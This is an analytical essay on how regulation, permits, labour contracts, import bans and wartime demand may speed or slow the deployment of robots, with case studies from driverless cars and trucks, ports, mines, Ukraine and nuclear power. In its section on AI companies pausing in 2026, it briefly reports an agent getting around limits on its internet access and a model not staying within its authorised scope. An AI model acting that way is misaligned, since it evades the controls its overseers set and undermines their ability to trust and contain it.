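European Union law sets safety requirements for machines. The Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some older guides give the original date of 14 January, which was later corrected, according to IBF Solutions. A maker must show that a machine meets the requirements before selling it, and an outside body must assess safety parts whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

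The rules for AI in machines are less settled. In July 2026, the EU took machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, so that makers would not face two assessments. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to put equivalent requirements into machinery law. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that no AI-specific legal duties will cover safety parts that use AI, such as a forklift's automatic emergency brake, in the meantime. EUROGIP notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply.

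Robot makers face lighter rules for now but don't know what rules will apply later. A company that starts designing a humanoid in 2027 may have to change the design in 2028. Industry groups have a similar complaint about cybersecurity. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) warns that authorities may interpret the new requirements differently. These problems add costs and delays, but a maker that has met the requirements can sell any number of robots.

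### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best natural experiment on how rules affect robots, because American states have written different rules for much the same machine. Florida has allowed cars with nobody inside on public roads since 2019. Yet Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did not open its service to the public in Tampa until September 2026, when it also opened in Denver and San Diego, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The law did not cause this seven-year gap. Waymo had to make its cars good enough, pay for them and choose which cities to enter first.

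California is stricter, requiring a robotaxi company to get permits from both the motor vehicle department and the public utilities commission. Waymo still completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to commission data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This shows that fast growth is possible under a demanding permit system once the machine works. It isn't evidence that strict rules help, because California also has large, rich cities and is Waymo's home state.

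Permits probably affected how Waymo expanded through California. But the motor vehicle department approved a much larger area, including San Diego, in late 2025, and the public service there opened about ten months later. By October 2026, Waymo had reached 14 American cities and was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It now also has ordinary commercial problems, as Hubbard finds that its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride.

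New York is the clearest case of law limiting how fast robots are deployed. In 2025, the city let Waymo test its cars only with a trained person behind the wheel, while the company was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. Snow and denser traffic might have slowed Waymo in New York anyway, but under this rule the company could not find out how well a driverless service would work there.

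The suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is harder to classify. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened.

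The suspension order applied only in California, but Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same law. So the suspension was a legal barrier that resulted from a failure of skill and a loss of trust. One bad accident could also shut down a robot maker, even in a country with permissive rules, if it scared off customers and investors.

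### Driverless trucks

Trucks are closer to industrial work because they carry the materials that factories need. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, but regular driverless freight runs on its public highways began only in 2025, when Aurora started hauling goods between Dallas and Houston. At first, its trucks ran only by day and in good weather. Most of that eight-year gap must be due to the technology.

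A few weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which built the truck. Texas law did not require an observer. A cautious supplier can restrict a robot as effectively as a law can, and regulators cannot lift that restriction.

California barred driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads and began rewriting the rule in 2025. A truck that could drive itself well enough for Texas would still have needed a human driver in California, so the law was the binding constraint there.

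| Case | Rule | What happened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Florida | Driverless operation legal since 2019 | Waymo opened to the public in Tampa in 2026 | Skill and cost |
| Cars in California | Permits from two agencies | 1.53 million Waymo rides in September 2026 | Skill at first, with some delay from permits |
| Cars in New York City | Person behind the wheel in 2025 tests | No driverless service in 2025 | Law |
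| Trucks in Texas | Driverless operation legal since 2017 | Regular highway freight began in 2025 | Skill |
| Trucks in California | Heavy driverless vehicles barred | State began rewriting the rule in 2025 | Law, once trucks worked elsewhere |

Driverless vehicles have been easier to introduce on private sites than on public roads. Mining companies in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks since 2008, long before such trucks could drive on highways. The owner of a closed site controls who enters and can redesign the roads for the machines. Most of the work in an industrial explosion would happen on sites like this, so evidence from public roads may overstate how much of an obstacle permission would be in mines and factories. That evidence also covers only driving and leaves out the jobs that matter most for robot skill, such as building a factory, which involves thousands of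 tasks.

### A union contract at the ports

Workers can also restrict machines without help from the state. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new contract in February 2025. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals until September 2030 and lets port companies add partly automated equipment only with guarantees for dockworkers' jobs.

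Such guarantees can become a limit when growth is fast. If each new crane required one more dockworker, a port could double its cranes only by doubling its crane staff, however capable the cranes' control systems were.

The contract probably isn't what limits automation at most ports, though. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and only a few terminals have automated since, perhaps because the equipment is expensive and the savings are uncertain. Shippers can also send some cargo through other coasts or countries. A similar contract covering the world's electricians would be far more serious, because every factory needs wiring and the work couldn't go elsewhere.

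### Permits for mines, factories and power

Permit times are hard to compare across countries because some figures are averages and others are legal deadlines. Times counted from the discovery of ore are also much longer than times counted from the permit application. Averages for China are especially scarce.

| Site | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Two-year limit since 2023 on the fullest federal environmental review, if the project needs one | Limit of 9 to 18 months for factories making clean-energy equipment | Tesla broke ground in Shanghai less than three months after its land deal |
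| Mine | About 29 years from discovery to production, according to S&P Global | Permit limit of 27 months for mines the EU considers strategic | Scarce data |
| Power plant | Median of nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to operation, for plants finished in 2023 | Up to nine years for wind-farm permits before recent reforms | Scarce data, but about five times as much new solar capacity as the US in 2024 |

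The American mining figure includes exploration, finance and construction as well as permits. The grid figure, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also includes construction and time developers spent waiting for money or equipment. Deadlines can be just as misleading, because an authority may miss them. Federal environmental impact statements took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, and lawsuits can follow approval.

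Two Tesla plants give a better comparison because the same company built both for the same purpose. In Shanghai, Tesla was making cars about a year after its land deal. It announced its plant near Berlin in November 2019 and received final approval in March 2022. By then it had built most of the plant under provisional permits, at its own risk, and a court had briefly stopped it from clearing trees. Construction dates alone could make these permitting delays look like slow building.

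Delays caused by rules can look like physical delays, because a company's accounts show that a project took four years without separating the months spent pouring concrete from the months spent waiting for approval. Physical delays can also be mistaken for regulatory ones. The owners of two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008 and received it four years later, in 2012, but the second reactor did not start commercial operation for another twelve years, until 2024. Safety rules did, however, cause some of the work during construction.

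Waiting for a permit should hurt growth less than waiting for a half-built factory to open, because a company that has not started building can still use its capital elsewhere. It can also apply early. If industry doubled every year and permits took four years, companies would have to apply today to build 16 times as much as they now build in a year. That would be possible if they could predict what they needed and officials could process all the applications in parallel.

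If officials could not approve new sites as fast as robots could build them, permits would limit growth. For example, if authorities approved only enough new mines each year to add a tenth of today's output, output would take ten years to double and another twenty to double again, however quickly robots could dig. Authorities could hire more staff or use AI to read applications, but public hearings and lawsuits would be harder to speed up.

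In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, so even projects that were otherwise ready could not be approved. A developer that had already bought its servers would have to leave them idle, and the wait would look like an ordinary construction delay.

Limits on new data centres are likely to have little effect on robots, because controlling robots would require few data centres. In Binder's central estimate, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. If each server drew 14 kilowatts, including cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre could control machines doing the work of about 900,000 people. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. Even so, a pause on new steel mills or machine-tool factories would probably do more damage, since they make up much more of what a growing economy has to build.

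### The American import ban

In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The ban covers humanoids and four-legged robots from every foreign country, and the stated reasons are spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign supplies. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can keep importing already approved models. Federal government purchases are exempt.

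Fixed industrial arms are also exempt, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The ban therefore doesn't cover the kind of robot that does most factory work today, but it does cover the kind that might do the remaining jobs. It will also become more restrictive over time, because makers may update an approved robot's software but can't change its hardware without a separate waiver. For example, an importer could give a 2026 humanoid a much better control model in 2028 but would need a waiver to give it better hands.

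A foreign maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption. Otherwise, a robot is exempt from the ban if American components make up more than 65% of its value, a threshold that rises to 70% in 2029. Meeting that threshold may be difficult even for a robot assembled in the United States. McKinsey estimates that actuators account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so one with entirely Chinese actuators would have an American share of at most 60%. The FCC might treat such a robot as foreign-made, which is a serious concern for Tesla because it has approved Chinese suppliers for Optimus.

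The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40. Research laboratories are among the main buyers of humanoids, and the cheapest models come from China. A laboratory with fewer robots gathers less data, so the cut would plausibly slow improvements in robot skills.

On the same day, the FCC imposed a similar ban on new foreign models of power inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. An automated economy that ran short of oil would need huge numbers of them. Models that are already approved can still enter the country, so the ban does not stop solar construction, but it could make expansion slower and more expensive until American factories produce enough inverters.

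### Support in China and proposed taxes in America

China, by contrast, has supported its own robot makers. In 2023, its industry ministry set a goal of mass-producing humanoids by 2025 and building a secure supply chain for them by 2027. In March 2025, the government announced a state-backed fund to draw about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) into robotics, AI and other new technologies over 20 years. That November, the state planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots, with more than 150 companies in the field.

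Evidence from China suggests that permission is not the main obstacle to using humanoids in other countries. Chinese humanoid makers have money, nearby suppliers and a government that wants them to succeed, but the country's factories are not full of humanoids, and even AgiBot has trouble finding profitable uses for them.

American politicians have begun to propose taxes on automation. The broadest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, which would pay for housing and dividends to the public, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts would give half their stock to the government, and that the bill counts makers of advanced robots as AI companies. Reason, a libertarian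 magazine, is hostile to the bill but describes its text in specific terms.

For robot production, the rules on company structure could matter more than the tax. According to Reason, companies would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest, and the new firms could not share staff or money with companies in other industries. If this applied to Optimus, Tesla would have to split its robot business from its car business. Converting car plants is one of the fastest ways to make robots in large numbers, and it would be much harder if the two businesses could not work together.

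Other proposals are narrower. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announces a bill against mass unemployment caused by AI. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and spend the money on work such as building houses and caring for children and old people. Senator Ruben Gallego's platform of October 2026, which is not yet a bill, goes further. It proposes a tax on robots to discourage layoffs and a 10% levy on data-centre revenue, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

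Taxes of this kind would slow growth without capping it, unless they were enormous. Binder's model still gives very fast growth when robots and computing cost ten times as much, so a tax that doubled the price of robots would have a modest effect. Such a tax could matter more now, when many humanoids barely pay for themselves, because makers would have fewer customers and less data from real work.

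### Which industries the rules reach

A rule threatens an industrial explosion most if it caps something that every factory needs and that no other place can supply.

| Industry | Rule that bears on it most | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Permits for new mines | Long delay, and a cap if approvals can't keep up |
| Energy | Permits, grid approvals and the US inverter ban | Long delay, with a temporary cap during a pause |
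| Construction and repair | Safety rules for robots near people | Delay until at least 2028 for balancing robots outside fences |
| Factory production | Safety rules for fenced robots | Small added cost |
| Robot making | US ban on new foreign models | Cap on imports to one country |
| Transport | Truck rules and port contracts | Local caps that some cargo can avoid |

Mining and energy are the most exposed to regulation, because a company can't move an ore body and power lines cross land that belongs to many people. In other industries, there is some evidence for Binder's argument that growth would move to wherever the rules allow it. Driverless freight began in Texas while California kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads. But a trucking company needs only a road and a depot, while a country that welcomed robot factories would also need copper, reducers, chips and power equipment. It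 would depend on other countries' mining permits and export rules for any of these it could not produce itself.

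## Whether military and commercial demand overcomes restrictions

Rules can keep robots out of some places for years, as they did with driverless vehicles in New York and California. Binder and several other forecasters expect such rules to fail in the end, because capable robots would bring so much money and military power that some government would always allow them.

### The argument from competition

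If robots could do most industrial work, their owners would make large profits, and the country where they worked could produce far more goods, including weapons. A country that banned them would become poorer and eventually weaker than one that allowed them. Some government would therefore permit robots, and the others would have to follow or accept a loss of power.

Binder argues that if one American state bans robots, investors will build their factories in the next state. If the United States gives robots up and China does not, China ends up with a far larger industrial base. If both countries agree to stop, they still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI that runs them. The reward for breaking the ban would remain, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." Countries with few people would have a particular reason to do so, since automated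 factories could let them field more firepower than a populous rival without such factories.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman accepts that planning rules in cities such as New York and San Francisco restrict building so tightly that a home costs several times what it costs to build. But China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly, and he thinks local governments would go out of their way to allow construction if it brought in enough money. He expects that the United Arab Emirates would permit what the United States forbade if that could multiply its income a hundredfold, and that stricter countries would then loosen their own rules. Cheap AI lawyers and officials would also speed up the paperwork.

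In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which American and Chinese leaders each fear that the other side is about to build robots and weapons in huge numbers, perhaps enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. He imagines AI companies hiring millions of people to build robot factories in special economic zones. Such zones would let a government suspend its ordinary rules only where the factories stood.

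Some people who take competition seriously still think restraint is possible. RAND, the American research organisation, finds few if any ways to restrict combinations of robot capabilities without risking economic competitiveness, and worries about Chinese dominance of robotics. It nevertheless recommends banning the most dangerous combinations, so it evidently thinks losing some competitiveness is sometimes justified. Forethought expects huge incentives to automate physical work but says that people may choose not to automate it fully.

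Davidson and MacAskill suggest in their Forethought podcast that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage, so that one could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. One plausible reason is that such a government can clear land, override objections and direct investment without waiting for courts. Comparing the permitting of Tesla's plants in Shanghai and Berlin gives a rough idea of the time this saves.

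The wartime record supports the claim less. American tank output grew much faster than Soviet output during the Second World War, although the Soviet Union was also losing territory and moving factories east. The argument from motive is stronger. Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this need. A ruler who fears the public therefore has more to gain from automated industry than an elected government does, but he would not necessarily build it well.

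### Assumptions about the permissive country

The argument that military and commercial demand will overcome restrictions assumes that the benefits of allowing robots appear early. At present, a government would gain little by abolishing its rules, because robots can do too little useful work. Competitive pressure would become strong only after robots could do much more.

Even then, a small country would need time to change the balance of power. The United Arab Emirates produces about half of one percent of world output. Its output would have to double between seven and eight times to match what the rest of the world makes today. If the first doubling took four and a half years, as in Binder's model of the transition, and each later doubling took a year and a half, reaching that level would take more than 14 years. Neighbours would notice the country's growing wealth within about five years,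 leaving them about a decade to copy it, bargain with it or interfere.

The argument also depends on one permissive country being enough. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes this for technologies that do not exist yet. Most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, which need capital, educated workers, the rule of law and a prospect of profit. If regulation destroys such a cluster, the work usually does not move abroad. Once a technology exists, however, other countries can see its benefits and copy its designs, so its spread is much harder to stop than its invention.

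If a capable robot already existed, a ban in one country would probably do little to stop others from building it, and Binder would be largely right. But strict rules in the two or three countries that host the leading laboratories could delay capable robots everywhere if those laboratories still had years of work to do. AI Impacts concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that finished software is easy to send abroad. Robotics research is harder to move because it also needs machines, test sites and people to operate them.

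Permissive countries may also be rarer than the argument suggests. In *The World Forager Elite*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why dozens of competing nations so often adopt the same restrictions. Most of the world copied American rules on aircraft, and China did not defy the consensus against human cloning, though many people had expected it to. He thinks regulators follow an international elite and get more blame for a failure if they departed from what others do. One of his readers offered the simpler explanation that regulators are criticized immediately for an accident, while the benefits lost through excessive caution are hard to see.

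Hanson chose examples that fit his view, and regulators sometimes disagree for decades, as they have over genetically modified crops. But his account is plausible for humanoids, because regulators in many countries are waiting for the same ISO standard. A country could therefore end up with restrictive rules without deciding to restrict robots.

Binder writes that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, but most would still have to import parts such as reducers and advanced chips. The military value of robots gives other governments a reason to withhold those parts. China's licences for magnets and America's ban on new foreign robots both came out of rivalry between the two countries. Binder also mentions that the US government temporarily placed export controls on an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Competition between states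 can loosen domestic rules while tightening trade restrictions, and those restrictions would hurt a small, permissive country most.

Besides withholding parts, two countries could try to stop a third from going ahead if they saw its rapid AI progress as a threat to their existence. Kokotajlo expects governments eventually to see another country's progress this way, much as they might see a hostile neighbour's nuclear weapons programme.

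In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop competition from deciding the outcome: a world government, strong coordination among states, or a large advantage for defenders. Nuclear weapons may already give defenders some of that advantage, since a country that can deter an invasion doesn't need to keep up in tanks and drones. Coordination depends on verification. Kokotajlo wants governments to develop ways to track AI chips because American and Chinese leaders would not trust each other's promises. An industrial explosion would be easier to monitor than an AI project in one respect, because nobody can hide thousands of new mines, power plants and factories from satellites, but governments that detect a violation might still be unable to stop it.

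### Ukraine's ground robots

War is the most likely source of demand strong enough to change rules. Near the front line in Ukraine, Russian drones attack almost any vehicle they find, so ordinary trucks can no longer safely bring supplies or collect the wounded. Soldiers who carry ammunition on foot face the same danger. Ukraine has therefore bought large numbers of unmanned ground vehicles, mostly small wheeled or tracked machines.

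Ukraine also changed how its army buys drones and ground robots. In 2023, the government shortened the procedure for approving new drones for service and let drone makers earn profits of up to 25%. Frontline units can now order drones and ground robots directly from Ukrainian manufacturers through online marketplaces. One of these marketplaces had delivered 1,028 ground robots worth 487 million hryvnia by June 2026, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). That is about $11,000 per robot. In May 2026, parliament exempted supplies of ground robots from value-added tax.

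Units also earn points for successful missions and can spend them on more equipment, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). This rewards the units that use robots most and lets manufacturers learn quickly which machines soldiers want. Approval is still required, and Brave1, a government body that supports military technology, tests the robots in conditions close to combat, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). In September 2026 the army's purchasing agency announced its first tender based on the defence ministry's own technical specifications, which suggests that more standard procedures are returning as the number of robots grows.

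The table gives monthly missions. The 2025 figures come from *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026), the January to August figures from *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026), and the October figure from the Kyiv Independent.

| Month | Ground robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| December 2025 | 5,251 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
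| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,940 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

Missions grew almost elevenfold in 11 months, doubling about every three months. The starting point is uncertain, because Yehorov's *War robotics* gives a figure of nearly 2,000 for November 2025. That was less than 1% of all unmanned missions that month, when flying drones made over 304,000 flights. The points system also gives units a reason to record every trip and perhaps to prefer easy ones.

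Orders have grown quickly too. In June, Ukraine's defence minister said the country was contracting for 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* (2026). The ministry's July count was lower, at more than 22,000, but still nearly twice the total for 2025. President Zelenskyy wants manufacturers to make 50,000 by the end of the year.

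Russia also uses ground robots, though wartime counts of its losses can be unreliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally is only 3,213 since 2022. Robots that survived drone hits could explain part of the difference.

Military demand quickly removed restrictions in Ukraine, but these were mostly the army's own purchasing rules, and the government that wrote them was also the customer. Nobody had to persuade a safety regulator, a planning court or a union. The case shows that a state at war will change its procedures for a useful machine, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the same state would let robots into civilian mines or onto building sites.

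### What the robots do and who steers them

The vast majority of missions are simple supply runs, according to the Kyiv Independent. The robots typically carry 200 to 300 kilograms per run. They also evacuate casualties, lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack. In one brigade, they handle 70% of frontline supply, its commander told the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation. The ministry aims for 100% across the whole front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026).

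Combat gets more attention. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position without infantry for the first time, though he did not specify the operation. These few successes show that armies will use robots for dangerous work, but not how often such attacks fail.

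Most of the growth in missions seems to come from more units using robots for the same work. The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in early June, while monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, so missions per unit fell slightly, from 64 to 61. Some of the growth comes from new tasks. In *Over 7,000 missions in January*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the minister says that robots now evacuate casualties routinely, but did so only occasionally six months earlier.

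People still do much of the thinking for ground robots. In News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), a company commander says that people provide "judgment, control, and responsibility". Yehorov describes the Lyut, a well-known armed model, as remotely controlled. The ministry reports a continuing need for trained operators and certified its first schools for them in 2025. The mission counts do not separate trips steered by a soldier from trips on which the robot drove itself.

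The army wants robots mainly to keep people out of danger, so even a fully teleoperated robot is worth buying if its operator works out of the line of fire, although it would save no labour in a factory. One unit told the Lowy Institute that a single robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or about five hours a trip. If every October mission took that long and needed one operator throughout, about 770 people working 200 hours a month could steer them all.

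Military buyers also tolerate prices and failure rates that factories would refuse. If a drone destroyed an $11,000 robot after 18 trips, each trip would have cost more than $600, not counting the operator's pay. That is expensive for moving a quarter of a tonne a few kilometres, but worth paying to save a soldier's life. Large military orders are therefore weak evidence that robots are ready for civilian work.

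War may still improve some robot skills that industry needs. Electronic jamming cuts the link between robot and operator, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to make robots that drive themselves over rough ground. Such robots would also be useful in mines and on building sites. Larger orders also support makers of motors, batteries and radios. However, supply runs would not teach robots manual work such as wiring a panel, aligning a shaft or finding a fault in a pump, because supply robots do not have to do it. Soldiers or mechanics load, unload and repair them.

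### Military robots and civil law

Other armies want cheap unmanned machines too. In 2023, the United States announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled several restrictions on buying small drones, and he later set a goal of supplying hundreds of thousands by 2027. Most of the American money goes to flying drones, which need little dexterity. China has displayed four-legged military robots, including one with a rifle on its back during a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, but these displays don't show how many robots its army has or what they can do without an operator.

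Military demand for robots can grow even where civil rules are strict, because the law often exempts or permits military uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. US policy allows autonomous weapons if senior officials review them and commanders keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The US import ban on mobile robots exempts federal government purchases.

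These exemptions are narrow, though. Under the AI Act, a company that adapts a military robot for civilian use has to follow the civil rules for that use. An army could therefore lawfully use a robot that its maker could not sell to a steel mill. Governments could widen the exemptions by declaring mines, chip plants and robot factories essential to defence, as they have done with many industries in wartime. If rivalry led to an industrial explosion, it would more likely be through such declarations than through a general repeal of safety law.

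### Profitable technologies that stayed restricted

Countries have held back useful technologies for decades despite competition. Some restricted nuclear power, genetically modified crops or supersonic airliners even though other countries went ahead with them.

| Technology | Restriction | Who went ahead | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Increasingly costly US safety rules from the 1970s | France, South Korea, China and others | A larger supply of low-carbon electricity |
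| Genetically modified crops | EU halt to new approvals from 1998 to 2004, and very little planting since | United States, Brazil, Argentina and others | Cheaper weed and pest control, and exports to Europe |
| Supersonic airliners | US ban on civil supersonic flight over land from 1973 | Britain and France over oceans, the Soviet Union briefly over land | Almost nothing |

In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No American reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. AI Impacts blames a "regulatory ratchet", in which the authorities kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also contributed. France built reactors on a large scale and came to get around 70% of its electricity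 from them. This reduced its need for imported fuel but did not make it richer or stronger than the United States, which could burn coal and gas instead.

Regulation of nuclear power in one country seems to have slowed innovation elsewhere as well. According to AI Impacts, countries that are building new nuclear reactors still use types developed before 1970. This suggests that a permissive country could build many copies of existing robots and still fail to develop better ones.

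Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted even though its farmers compete with American and Brazilian ones. European farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Yet the EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year, most of it from modified plants. Trade gave European consumers part of the benefit without a change in the rules. A country that banned robots could likewise import cheap machines from a country that allowed robots. It would lose the factories, but the imports would make its ban less painful and so more durable.

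Brazil's experience with genetically modified soya fits the argument from competition better. Farmers in the south smuggled the seeds from Argentina in the 1990s and planted them illegally. The government temporarily allowed the crop in 2003 and passed a permanent law in 2005. The seeds already worked, were easy to copy and paid off within a season, whereas a robot factory takes longer to pay off and is much harder to smuggle into a country.

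The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted for more than 50 years before President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025. Air forces kept their supersonic jets during that time. Concorde could fly at full speed only over the sea, and airlines put 14 of the aircraft into service before retiring them in 2003. The Soviet Union flew passengers on its own supersonic airliner for about seven months. These airliners burned so much fuel that few routes could have made money anyway, so nobody lost much money by obeying the ban.

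AI Impacts adds weapons to the list. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. No country openly has a biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union ran a secret one after signing the treaty that banned it. Military demand overcame the ban in a field where a few laboratories can do the work without being detected.

Binder could fairly reply that the benefits of these technologies don't compound. A country without nuclear power paid somewhat more for electricity every year, whereas a country without an industry that doubled annually would be behind by a factor of 32 after five years and could not make up the difference with coal, gas or imports. The historical cases are therefore good evidence against the general claim that competition defeats every restriction, but much weaker evidence about a technology with far larger rewards. They also suggest that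 governments respond to benefits they can see, and the compounding would be visible only after growth had begun.

### AI companies that paused in 2026

AI companies faced a similar choice between caution and large revenues in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Earlier that month it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped most work on its most capable models in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By then, OpenAI's sales were running at more than $40 billion a year.

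Strong commercial demand did not prevent these pauses. But they were voluntary, and the company had found faults that could harm its customers and its reputation. The pauses are more like Cruise's decision to stop its robotaxis after a serious accident than a law that restricts a working machine. The known pauses in August lasted weeks, while the restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops lasted decades.

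Competitors also kept going, with Anthropic releasing a new model on 22 September and Google announcing one on 30 September. Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) describes a new policy under which the company would no longer stop for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead. This is direct evidence that competition weakens restraint when each company acts alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down.

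Trump rejected slowing down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But his administration's import ban may matter more for robots, because it restricts the supply of machines even though the administration opposes limits on American companies.

### Why demand cannot supply missing skills

In these cases, demand overcame restrictions when the technology already worked, the benefit came quickly, and the people who wanted it could change the rules or get around them. Ukraine's army and Brazil's soya farmers met all these conditions. So did mining companies in Western Australia, since they controlled the sites where their driverless trucks ran. Restrictions lasted where the gain was small, substitutes existed, or the people who would benefit had little influence over the regulator. Capable industrial robots would probably meet the conditions for overcoming restrictions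 in at least some countries, so restrictions seem more likely to delay production than to limit it permanently, unless the largest powers agreed to enforce them.

Demand has much less effect when the machine does not work. In 2000, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. The army had money, its own test ranges and an exemption from most traffic law, but it fell far short of the goal. In 2004, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles.

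DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped widen what machines could do by offering a prize for driverless vehicles. No team won the first race in 2004, but five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and Google hired engineers from the leading teams when it began its driverless car project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which did not open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, 16 years after the first race. Driving is a much narrower skill than industrial repair or construction.

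The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima created an urgent need for robots. People could not safely approach the melted fuel, the government wanted it removed, and no rule reserved the job for human workers. But robots failed repeatedly in the damaged buildings, partly because radiation destroyed their electronics and rubble blocked their way. The plant's operator did not recover its first sample of the fuel until November 2024, and that sample weighed less than a gram, out of about 880 tonnes.
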